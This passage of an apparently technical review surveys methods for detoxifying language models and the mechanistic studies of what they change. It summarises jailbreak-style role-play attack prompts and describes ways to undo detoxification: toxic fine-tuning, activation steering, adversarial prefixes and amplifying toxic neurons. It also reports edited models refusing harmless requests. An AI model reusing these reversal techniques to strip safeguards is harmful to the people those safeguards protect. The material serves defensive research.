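| None | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments (the toxic copy) | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the task vector | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Subtracting a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
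| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Training backwards on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |

These percentages count single outputs, so they cannot be compared with the toxicity probabilities in the previous section. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Training backwards has the best figure in the first column, but it destroyed the model.

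A toxic copy learns more than toxicity. It also gets better at writing comments in general, and subtraction removes that too. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, tried to separate the two with a method they call Ext-Sub, short for extraction before subtraction. They worked with LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product the network adds to a large weight matrix while the original weights stay fixed. They trained an "expert" adapter for LLaMA-7B on ordinary instructions and answers, and an "anti-expert" on instructions with toxic answers. Ext-Sub then combines the two adapters row by row:

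1. It scales the expert's row v⁺ and the anti-expert's row v⁻ to length 1 and adds them. The sum, g, points midway between the two and represents the general ability they share.
2. It splits v⁻ into a part along g, which counts as general ability, and a remainder, which counts as the unwanted ability.
3. It subtracts λ times the remainder from v⁺.

As a formula:

new row = v⁺ − λ [v⁻ − (v⁻ · g / |g|²) g]

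Suppose v⁺ is (1, 0) and v⁻ is (0.8, 0.6). With λ = 1, direct subtraction leaves (0.2, −0.6), which removes most of what the expert learned in the first coordinate. In Ext-Sub, g is (1.8, 0.6), the part of v⁻ along g is (0.9, 0.3) and the remainder is (−0.1, 0.3). Subtracting only the remainder gives a new row of (1.1, −0.3), which preserves the expert's contribution. The method assumes that g, the direction midway between v⁺ and v⁻, holds general ability. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is that the method works.

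The toxicity test used 200 instructions, half of them toxic, and counted a response as toxic if it scored above 0.8 on Detoxify. With an expert trained on Alpaca-GPT4, 12.5% of responses were toxic. Direct subtraction lowered this to 10.0% and Ext-Sub to 6.0%. With an expert trained on WizardLM, 14.5% were toxic. Direct subtraction raised this to 16.0%, while Ext-Sub lowered it to 10.5%. In a test this small, the difference between 10% and 6% is only eight responses.

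Hu and colleagues also built an anti-expert for untruthfulness by training on false answers that ChatGPT wrote. Ext-Sub raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 31.3% to 34.6%, while direct subtraction raised it to 32.3%.

Ext-Sub's clearer advantage is that it works with a larger λ. Above about 0.6, direct subtraction made the truthfulness model repeat itself. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster, the model answered the tortoise and then kept repeating that the animal moves slowly and steadily. With the same λ, the Ext-Sub model answered coherently and correctly. Direct subtraction produced lower toxicity scores than Ext-Sub at equal values of λ, but Hu and colleagues warn that the classifier is unreliable on abnormal text, and they left highly repetitive models out of the results above.

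They then removed both toxicity and untruthfulness from one model. Unlike direct subtraction, Ext-Sub gives different weights depending on the order, because the first subtraction changes the expert that the second one uses for comparison. With Alpaca-GPT4, 5.0% of responses were toxic when toxicity was removed first and 7.0% when untruthfulness was. With WizardLM, the figures were 11.5% and 10.5%. The paper describes the effect of order as significant, especially for toxicity, but the differences are only four responses with Alpaca-GPT4 and two with WizardLM, in opposite directions. In both cases, the average toxicity score was slightly lower when toxicity was removed first.

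*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports the same weakness in plain subtraction, which failed to make LLaMA-2-7B much less toxic without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The remedy was to compare the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, whose training material included physics books and Roman novels, and to subtract only what the toxic vector did not share with them. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

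### Tuning one matrix on one example

Wang and colleagues edit a model to refuse harmful requests, so their results concern whether answers are safe, not whether the wording is toxic. For their data set, SafeEdit, GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, such as illegal activity, privacy and offensive language. The team combined these with 48 attack prompts, many of which ask the model to play a role, such as a villain explaining a plan step by step. Each entry also has a safe answer, in which GPT-4 refuses and explains why, and an unsafe answer from an older OpenAI model. The test set contains 1,350 combinations of question and attack.

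Their editing method, DINM, needs only one such entry:

1. It runs the safe and unsafe answers through the model and compares the activations after each layer. It selects the layer where they are furthest apart, ℓ = argmax ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖, and calls this the toxic layer.
2. Within that layer it selects a single matrix, the second of the two in the feed-forward block, which determines the block's output.
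3. It trains this matrix for several steps and leaves all other weights alone. The training makes the safe answer more likely and penalises any change in the model's word probabilities on an unrelated, harmless request.

The quantity it minimises in the third step is

L = c × [−log P(safe answer | harmful prompt)] + KL(edited model, original model),

where KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are on the harmless request, and c sets the balance between the two aims. DINM also appends a short instruction to every user's message, telling the model to give a correct answer if the request is reasonable.

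In the main experiment, the researchers edited the model with one test case at a time and tested it immediately after each edit. They tested it on the harmful question without an attack, the same question with a different attack, a different question with the same attack, and a different question with a different attack. Generalised defence is the average share of safe answers across these four tests. A classifier with about 97% accuracy judged whether the answers were safe.

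| Model | Version | Generalised defence | TriviaQA | Summarisation | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Original | 43.51% | 55.15% | 22.29 | 6.66 |
| | DINM | 86.74% | 53.37% | 20.22 | 5.28 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 47.30% | 51.24% | 16.43 | 5.34 |
| | DINM | 96.84% | 47.53% | 13.01 | 4.58 |

TriviaQA tests general knowledge, the summarisation score measures overlap with a reference summary, and the fluency score is based on word sequences. Wang and colleagues call the side effects relatively minor, though Mistral's summarisation score fell by about a fifth. Some of the damage came from edited models refusing harmless questions. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, they usually apologised and said they had no opinions. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that DINM tends to produce repetitive sentences. In 2026, Dong, Tang and colleagues found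 that some edited models produce broken text, which can inflate scores of this kind.

Much of DINM's gain comes from the instruction. The original paper tested the instruction and the edit separately. The next table shows the average rate of safe answers across five kinds of prompt: the four above and the prompt used for the edit.

| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
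| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 43.7% | 64.8% | 81.7% | 88.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 71.6% | 80.3% | 96.6% |

The instruction alone, with no change to the weights, achieved about half of the full improvement. Because the software adds the instruction to each message, a later update to the model can't erase it. Part of the defence could therefore outlast the edit, as long as the updated model still follows the instruction.

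The choice of layer also mattered. When the team edited a random layer, the average fell from 88.6% to 80.3% for LLaMA2 and from 96.6% to 67.9% for Mistral, which scored 71.6% with the instruction alone and no edit. Removing the penalty for changing answers to harmless requests had less effect than one might expect. Defence rose by about a point on both models, while TriviaQA accuracy rose slightly on LLaMA2 and fell slightly on Mistral.

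On a separate test set, DINM produced more safe answers than preference training with DPO, although DINM used one example and DPO used the full training set. For LLaMA2, 92.2% of answers were safe with DINM and 84.2% with DPO, and for Mistral the figures were 97.1% and 93.7%. DPO also cut Mistral's TriviaQA accuracy from 51% to 6%, so the training probably went badly wrong, and a better-tuned run would be a fairer comparison. Fine-tuning a single layer on one example gave LLaMA2 a generalised defence of 74.0% with almost no loss on the general tasks, but Mistral reached only 57.4%.

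### Applying the edit only to harmful requests

General-knowledge and summarisation tests can miss a model's refusals of ordinary requests. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a locality measure to SafeEdit. The original and edited models receive the same harmless instructions, and the measure scores how similar their answers are in meaning, on a scale up to 100.

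DINM did very badly on locality. After a DINM edit, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scored only 3.9, while LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 13.6 and an instruction-tuned Mistral scored 66.2. The edited LLaMA3 model still answered 63.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 64.8% before, but when a user asked what food to get for a girlfriend who was ill, it refused and then apologised repeatedly. The side effects reported in the original DINM paper therefore understate the harm to everyday use.

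The alternative from Lu, Zhou and colleagues, ToxEdit, keeps the original matrix and adds an edited copy beside it. The model processes each request as usual up to a chosen layer, where a simple classifier predicts from the activations at the last token whether the request is harmful. Requests classified as harmful continue through the edited copy, and the rest continue through the original. The team trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. It worked best between layers 10 and 15, where it made almost no errors. They tuned the copy on one harmful prompt and a safe answer, much as in DINM, but without a penalty for changing harmless answers, since harmless requests should never reach the copy.

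| Model | Method | Generalised defence | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | DINM | 99.4% | 3.9 |
| | ToxEdit | 98.6% | 95.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | DINM | 86.7% | 13.6 |
| | ToxEdit | 98.7% | 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DINM | 74.0% | 66.2 |
| | ToxEdit | 98.0% | 94.6 |

In an ablation on LLaMA3, removing ToxEdit's detector and sending every request through the edited matrix raised generalised defence slightly, from 98.6% to 99.3%, but reduced locality from 95.36 to 6.71. Fluency on harmless requests fell from 8.1 to 2.5. The edit is therefore about as destructive as DINM's, and ToxEdit limits the damage by routing most requests around the edited matrix.

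A detector works best when its training prompts resemble the requests it meets. When Lu, Zhou and colleagues trained it on 1,000 prompts from other sources and tested it on SafeEdit, defence stayed near 100% but locality fell by 30 points, to about 65. This suggests that the detector was sending many harmless requests to the edited matrix, though they describe the reduction as slight. A later update could cause similar mistakes by shifting the activations that the detector reads, even if the update left the edited matrix intact.

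### Removing toxic directions from the network

The next two methods return to the toxicity of wording. Both assume that toxicity corresponds to something identifiable in a model's activations. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, look for a few directions that separate toxic from non-toxic text, and then change the weights so that part of the network can no longer write anything along those directions. Their method, ProFS, has four steps for each layer it edits:

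1. It runs pairs of toxic and non-toxic passages through the model and subtracts the non-toxic activations from the toxic ones. Each pair gives one row of a matrix T.
2. It removes from T the component along μ, the average activation for non-toxic text. This component mostly reflects common words and punctuation, which the model needs.
3. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a matrix, to extract the top k directions v₁ to v_k. In GPT-2, the first two corresponded to swear words and insults, and the next two to topics such as politics.
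4. It removes those directions from the output of the layer's second feed-forward matrix W, the same kind of matrix that DINM edits:

W_new = (I − P) W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. For example, in two dimensions with one toxic direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), if the matrix originally output (2, 1), the part of that output along v has length 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v, or (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The part of the output at right angles to v does not change.

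On GPT-2 medium, ProFS reduced the average toxicity score for provocative prompts from 48.0% to 26.8% using 500 pairs, and to 30.6% using 50. With 500 pairs, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced toxicity only to 36.4%, but left perplexity almost unchanged at 29.9. With 500 pairs, the ProFS edit took 16 seconds, compared with 187 for DPO. The decoding method DExperts reduced toxicity further, to 13.9%, but made the output less fluent.

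ProFS also tolerates mislabelled data. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half the pairs, ProFS still lowered toxicity to 28.2%, whereas DPO made the model slightly more toxic than the original, at 51.4%. Swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of one row of T, so the directions ProFS finds in T still lie along the same lines.

The second step was essential. Without it, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity tripled to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. Choosing too many directions, or the wrong ones, could do similar damage. On four larger models, average accuracy across seven language tasks changed by less than one percentage point. The edit changes only feed-forward blocks, so it cannot remove any toxic information carried by the attention blocks.

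*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, a method that trains a language model so that toxic and non-toxic text look alike in its activations. Each training prompt has one toxic and one non-toxic continuation. At every token, a small network called a discriminator learns to predict from the model's activations, just before they are turned into word probabilities, which kind of continuation they came from. The language model learns at the same time to make the discriminator fail.

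The model could fool the discriminator by making all its activations meaningless. To prevent this, a second term keeps its word probabilities on non-toxic text close to those of the original model. The language model minimises

α L_retain − (1 − α) L_disc,

where L_retain is the distance from the original model's probabilities on non-toxic text, L_disc is the discriminator's error and α sets the balance. The discriminator meanwhile tries to minimise L_disc. If toxic and non-toxic continuations produced identical activations at the final layer, the model would have to assign the same probabilities to the next word after both, so it could not build on a toxic beginning any more readily than on a clean one. In practice the match is approximate.

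REPO reduced GPT-2 Small's average Perspective score on provocative prompts from 0.51 to 0.19, while perplexity barely changed, from 28.0 to 28.2. For Gemma-2B, a newer Google model without safety training, the score fell from 0.49 to 0.22, and accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed at 42%. DPO came close on Gemma, at 0.24. A version of REPO that averaged activations over short segments, instead of reading each token separately, detoxified less well for the same loss of quality. Sepahvand and colleagues did not use human raters or test models larger than Gemma-2B, so the method's effect on current chat models is unknown.

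### How much each method changes

The methods range from changing every weight to changing none of the original weights. The percentages for DINM and ProFS in this table are calculated from the sizes of the matrices.

| Method | Weights changed | Nature of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight subtraction | All 774 million in GPT-2 Large | A multiple of the change from toxic fine-tuning |
| Ext-Sub | None of the originals; an adapter with 0.124% as many trained weights as LLaMA-7B | Removes part of one adapter from another |
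| DINM | One matrix, about 0.7% of LLaMA2-7B | Several training steps on one example |
| ToxEdit | None of the originals; a copy of one matrix | Several training steps on one example |
| ProFS | One matrix per layer in the upper layers, about 12% to 17% of GPT-2 medium | Removes 2 of 1,024 output directions |
| REPO | All weights in GPT-2; an adapter in Gemma-2B | Larger than in DPO, mainly from the middle layers onwards |

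A small edit is less likely to overlap with a later update, but an overlap can damage more of it. Factual editors such as MEMIT also change feed-forward matrices in selected layers. If one of them rewrote the matrix that DINM had tuned, it could undo much of the detoxification. An edit to another layer would leave DINM's matrix unchanged, though it might change the activations that matrix receives. With ToxEdit, a factual edit to the original matrix would not change the copy, so the model could give the new fact in response to harmless requests and the old one in response to requests the detector flags as harmful.

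Quantization changes nearly all weights, so the size of an edit matters more than its location. Suppose rounding allows only multiples of 0.02. If an edit raises a weight from 0.123 to 0.126, the edit disappears because both values round to 0.12. If it raises the weight to 0.143, the result rounds to 0.14 and most of the change survives. Among millions of weights, some lie so close to a rounding boundary that even a tiny edit moves them across it, so quantization would probably distort a small, widely spread edit without deleting it completely.

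In this group, only Sepahvand and colleagues measured what happens when someone changes the weights again. They fine-tuned detoxified models on ten toxic examples and then repeated the test with provocative prompts. The last column shows how much of the original reduction in toxicity disappeared.

| Model | Method | Original toxicity | After detoxification | After fine-tuning | Reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
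| GPT-2 medium | REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
| | DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
| Gemma-2B | REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 15% |
| | DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 25% |

REPO had moved the weights further than DPO and kept more of its benefit after fine-tuning. Sepahvand and colleagues link the two, citing earlier work in which unlearning methods that moved the weights further were harder to reverse. But REPO also trains the model to do something different from DPO, so distance may not be the cause. The table also doesn't show how toxic the original models would become after the same fine-tuning. Circuit Breakers, another method that trains on activations, ended with a toxicity score of 0.678 on GPT-2 medium, well above the original model's 0.513. The ten fine-tuning examples evidently teach new toxicity as well as restoring the old, so some of the rise in every row might have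 occurred even if the models had never been detoxified.

Fine-tuning on clean text is closer to an ordinary update. It left REPO's scores almost unchanged, at 0.207 for GPT-2 medium and 0.216 for Gemma. DPO's score rose only to 0.237 on GPT-2 medium but reached 0.304 on Gemma, the same as after fine-tuning on the toxic examples. Harmless training can therefore weaken detoxification, at least for DPO on Gemma.

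Some edits are also easy to repeat after an update. A developer who has kept the task vector can subtract it again, though a second full subtraction would overshoot if the first was still intact. Projection avoids this problem because removing a direction that is already gone changes nothing. With ProFS, a developer could reapply the projection in seconds after each factual edit, but this would remove any part of the new fact that lay along the toxic directions. If the update had moved those directions, the developer would have to find them again from the paired passages.

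## Studies of what detoxification changes inside the model

Sepahvand and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten toxic examples restored part of the toxicity that GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B had lost through detoxification. This quick return suggests that detoxification had suppressed the capacity for toxic text rather than removed it, leaving the weights that produce such text in place but mostly unused. A later update could accidentally revive a suppressed capacity, but a model would have to relearn the capacity if those weights, or the information they depend on, no longer existed.

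### How preference training bypasses toxic vectors

The best-known evidence for suppression comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who took GPT-2 medium apart before and after preference training with DPO. Each of the model's 24 layers has a feed-forward block with 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two lists of weights, a key k and a value v. If x stands for the activations that reach the block, its output is

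output = σ(x · k₁) v₁ + σ(x · k₂) v₂ + … + σ(x · k₄₀₉₆) v₄₀₉₆.

The dot product x · k measures how well the activations match the key. The function σ passes large positive matches almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. A neuron therefore fires when the activations match its key, and its value vector determines what it adds to the activations passed to later layers. Adding a value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely, so researchers can list the words each neuron promotes.

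Lee and colleagues looked for neurons that promote toxic words:

1. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the final layer's activations whether a comment was toxic. It was right 94% of the time. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations.
2. They picked the 128 value vectors that pointed most nearly in that direction.
3. They listed the words these vectors promoted. One in layer 19 promoted swear words, and one in layer 12 promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant".
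4. They subtracted the vectors from the final activations while the model wrote. Subtracting the layer-19 vector alone lowered average toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

The last step matters most, because a vector can resemble toxic text without contributing to it.

DPO then reduced toxicity to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic neurons fired less because many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the activations reaching them away from the toxic keys.

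As an invented example, suppose the dot product between a provocative prompt and a toxic key was originally 0.6, for which σ gives 0.44. If the offset lowers the dot product to 0.1, σ gives 0.05, and the neuron adds only about an eighth as much of its toxic vector as before.

To confirm that the toxic vectors still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the toxic keys by ten in the detoxified model. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, close to its level before DPO, while perplexity stayed at 23.3. In the example, the same scaling would raise the match from 0.1 to 1.0 and the output of σ from 0.05 to 0.84. The experiment is good evidence that DPO left the mechanism that produces toxic text intact. It is weaker evidence about how easily an ordinary update would reactivate that mechanism, because a tenfold increase is far larger than any change DPO made and would probably make the untreated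 model more toxic too.

### A more widely spread effect

If DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons, suppressing those neurons directly should have nearly the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), again including Lee, tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They ran each original model with chosen neurons fixed at the average output they had after DPO, a technique called activation patching. The table gives average toxicity on the same 1,199 prompts, this time scored with Detoxify.

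| Model | Untreated | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. The four groups in the next column contain 52% to 58% of all neurons. They include every neuron that DPO shifted in the helpful direction, whether it points towards or away from the toxic direction and whether its output is positive or negative. DPO shifted the rest in the opposite direction, so its effect is the net result of two large opposing shifts. Patching only the helpful neurons leaves the others out, which probably explains why it outperformed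 DPO on GPT-2 and Mistral.

Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without any training. They changed the output of 55% of the neurons by just 1%, lowering it for neurons that promote toxicity and raising it for those that counteract toxicity. Toxicity fell to DPO's level in Llama and below it in the other three models. However, the generated text overlapped less with real Wikipedia continuations than it did after DPO.

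Both papers conclude that DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the model able to produce toxic text. They differ on how DPO suppresses that ability. Lee and colleagues emphasise the reduced firing of a few toxic neurons, while Yang and colleagues attribute most of the drop in toxicity to small shifts across the whole network. The seven-key experiment is consistent with both explanations, because amplifying a few neurons can make a model toxic even if reducing their activity was only a small part of what DPO did.

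Yang and colleagues describe harmful capabilities after DPO as "thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. They infer this from the pattern of shifts. The same pattern could also offer some protection, since an update to one layer would leave the shifts in the other layers intact.

Their layer-by-layer results are less certain than the patching results because they compared every neuron with a single direction from the final layer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports separate probes for several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and most pairs of layers had toxic directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5. A neuron in an early layer could therefore contribute substantially to toxicity and still look neutral when compared with the final layer's direction.

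### Testing for removal

A probe trained before detoxification may stop working afterwards only because toxicity now corresponds to a different direction. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a stricter check, which is to train new probes on the detoxified model's activations. If these also fail, toxicity is no longer detectable in any simple form. If they succeed, that doesn't prove the model would readily write insults, because it needs some internal representation of an insult to recognise one in a user's message.

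Attempts to reverse detoxification test more directly whether a model can still produce toxic text. Sepahvand and colleagues designed REPO to erase toxicity from a model's activations. On a sample toxic passage, REPO's changes were concentrated in the later layers and at the toxic words, while DPO's were weaker and more spread out. The team then tried to undo each method without retraining, by computing the average difference between the original and detoxified models' activations on toxic text and removing that direction from the detoxified model's activations as it ran.

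In GPT-2 medium, this procedure raised toxicity from 0.206 to 0.308 in the model trained with REPO and from 0.224 to 0.315 in the one trained with DPO. The original model scored 0.513. REPO, which was designed to erase toxic behavior, therefore left about as much of it recoverable as DPO, which suppresses it. In Gemma-2B, the same procedure raised toxicity by less than 0.005 for either method. This could mean that both methods removed the toxic behavior, or that a single direction doesn't capture what detoxification changed in that model.

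Another attack used prefixes chosen to push the detoxified model's activations back towards those of the original. These prefixes raised the toxicity of GPT-2 medium to 0.660 when it had been detoxified with DPO, but only to 0.208 when it had been detoxified with REPO. REPO seems closer to removal than DPO, though the first attack shows that the removal is incomplete.

### Where toxicity appears and where edits work

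An edit could in principle delete toxicity at its source, if researchers knew where to find it. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for the source in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They collected 1,298 prompts that seemed harmless but usually drew toxic continuations, and applied a method called causal tracing:

1. They ran the model on a prompt and recorded its activations and the probability of the first toxic word.
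2. They ran it again with noise added to the most provocative phrase in the prompt, which made the toxic word less likely.
3. They restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time and measured how much of the word's probability came back.

For most prompts, the feed-forward blocks of the first six layers had the largest effect. Lee and colleagues found their vectors much deeper in the network, in layers 12 to 19 of a 24-layer model. However, causal tracing identifies layers that process the provocative phrase, while Lee and colleagues searched for neurons that promote the toxic word itself.

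Das and colleagues then edited the model with MEMIT, a method for editing facts. They supplied a stock refusal to engage with provocative prompts in place of a new fact. They compared edits to the layers that tracing had located with edits to layers chosen at random.

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| One located layer | 56.2% | 88.6 |
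| One random layer (average of five runs) | 47.5% | 88.1 |
| Several located layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity more than editing the located layers, at almost the same perplexity. Some of this advantage is probably not real, because the random edits also produced broken text. When GPT-3.5 rated a sample for coherence, the located edits scored higher.

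Editing the located layers worked better when the team deleted toxic associations than when it replaced them. Deletion lowers the probability of the toxic word without specifying what the model should generate instead. On 100 prompts, deletion in the located layers left 22% of continuations toxic with a coherence score of 3.82, while replacement left 31% toxic with a score of 3.29. Deletion in random early layers left only 19% toxic, but perplexity was 126, compared with 102 for deletion in the located layers.

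These results weaken the usual argument for localized edits, that finding where a behaviour arises tells a developer where to change it. Das and colleagues cite earlier work that reached a similar conclusion about facts. Tracing shows which layers carry the information that leads to a toxic word, but an edit in a later layer can still block it. Location may matter more for limiting the damage an edit does than for reducing toxicity. The evidence either way is limited, because the team tested one model from 2019 and measured toxicity on the same prompts they had used for editing. DINM, by contrast, worked better in its chosen layer than in a random one.

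### Damping neurons that respond to toxic text

Some methods skip the search for a source and adjust whatever responds to toxicity. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treat every feed-forward neuron as a tiny toxicity classifier. They record its strongest response to each of 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments and compute its AUROC, the probability that it responds more strongly to a random toxic comment than to a random harmless one. A neuron that responds to both alike scores 0.5. Their method, AurA, multiplies the output of each neuron that scores above 0.5 by

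α = 1 − 2 (AUROC − 0.5).

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 keeps 40% of its output, and one with 0.55 keeps 90%. The method needs no tuning, and running the model takes no more compute than before. Suau and colleagues measured toxicity on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with an open classifier, and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
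|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.289 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

AurA lowered Falcon-7B's accuracy on five general question-answering and reasoning tasks by about two points and did not change Mistral's. It also halved toxicity on average when prompts told an instruction-tuned Falcon to be toxic. It failed on a few prompts that asked the model to be unethical and foolish, possibly because the comments used to score the neurons contained little unethical or foolish content.

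Damping neurons works better than switching them off. In MPT-7B, setting every neuron with an above-chance score to zero raised perplexity above 1,000. Most of these neurons evidently have other functions too, and the model needs some of their output. However, zeroing a smaller, carefully chosen set reduced toxicity more than AurA did in Llama-2 and Mistral, though the right number of neurons to zero differed between models.

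AurA is defined on activations, but a developer can write it permanently into the weights. Multiplying a neuron's output by 0.4 is the same as multiplying its row in the weight matrix and its bias by 0.4.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so damping it can affect more than toxicity. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to separate these responses. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few are active at once. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) fed a string of insults and profanity into existing autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, noted which features responded most often, and checked by hand that they concerned toxic language.

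They then subtracted a toxic feature's direction v from the activations as the model wrote:

x_new = x − αv.

The software can do this at every token, throughout any text that triggers the feature, or only at the tokens that trigger it. The size of α depends on a chosen strength, from 0.5 to 2.5, and on the largest activation the feature reached in the autoencoder's training data.

In GPT-2 Small, constant steering at strengths of 2 and above brought toxicity close to zero, but nearly all the output was already incoherent at 1.5, so those low scores are not evidence of detoxification. Steering worked much better in Gemma-2-2B, where a strength of 2.5 reduced toxicity to 0.11, lower than with DPO or any other method tested, and fluency stayed about the same. Gemma is larger and its autoencoder has a different design, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations for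 the better result. Both models mostly kept their benchmark accuracy, and the largest drop was about 6%, for GPT-2 on one reading task.

Detoxification worked less well when Goyal and colleagues used an autoencoder with more features for Gemma. With 65,000 features instead of 16,000, toxicity after steering was 0.06 higher on average. The broad toxic feature had split into several narrow ones, so removing one left the others in place. Steering with all of them together removed most of that increase.

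Goyal and colleagues argue that a model should keep its knowledge about toxic language and only stop producing it, partly because methods that edit or erase knowledge could be used maliciously. They asked an instruction-tuned Gemma about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful, with and without steering. The steered model gave similar explanations, with some of the offensive words censored or garbled. They checked only a few answers by hand. The aim is still sensible, because a model needs this knowledge to help moderators or explain a slur to a language learner.

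The argument supports suppression but conflicts with the case for durability. A model that can still predict abusive text has kept much of what it needs to write it. AurA, by contrast, raised perplexity on toxic comments by a median of 193, so the damped models became much worse at predicting such text. Suau and colleagues count this as a success, but it could be a drawback in a model meant to recognise abuse.

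### Selecting attention heads by a causal criterion

Feed-forward neurons are only part of the network. Attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, may contribute to toxicity too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, rank heads by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

PNS = P(the text is toxic with the head's signal and would not be toxic without it).

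Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the signal, so the team estimates a lower bound from ordinary examples and corrects for topic and style, which affect many heads at once. The software then shifts the selected heads' activations along the average difference between non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences.

Steering 36 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 attention heads lowered average toxicity on a set of ToxiGen paraphrases from 0.250 to 0.183 and left perplexity at 13.0. An older procedure, which selects the heads whose activations best predict toxicity, lowered toxicity only to 0.208 and raised perplexity to 19.4. When two of the paper's authors rated 60 outputs blind, the share rated toxic fell from 24.0% to 18.4%. Steering had little effect on the larger Vicuna-13B, whose toxicity was 0.213 before steering and between 0.204 and 0.215 after.

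The most informative experiment switched heads off without any steering. Removing Llama's 36 top-ranked heads lowered toxicity only to 0.209, about five sixths of its original level, so the model doesn't need those heads to produce most of its toxic text, although the criterion's name suggests that it does. The ranking does find heads that matter, since removing 36 heads selected by the older procedure lowered toxicity only to 0.239 and worsened perplexity more.

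Steering also lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 51.4% to 46.7% at the main setting. It doubled the time per response, from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds. Steering twice as many heads at twice the strength reduced toxicity on another data set to 0.01, but mostly because it ruined the text, which a language model rated 0.45 out of 2 for fluency.

The team also fine-tuned the selected heads to concentrate toxicity in them. This reduced toxicity from 0.250 to 0.231 without steering and to 0.169 with it.

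### Predictions for later updates

These mechanisms suggest how detoxified models might respond to later updates. The following are predictions, because none of the studies above went on to compress a detoxified model or correct facts in it.

Quantization rounds a model's weights, which would probably distort DPO's small, widely spread adjustments, while the much larger toxic vectors would survive. Toxicity could then move back towards its original level, unless the rounding errors mostly cancel out across so many neurons. AurA's changes should survive better because many quantization schemes give each row of a matrix its own scale. If AurA has multiplied a whole row by 0.4, the scale shrinks by the same factor and the rounded values stay the same, so the damping is preserved.

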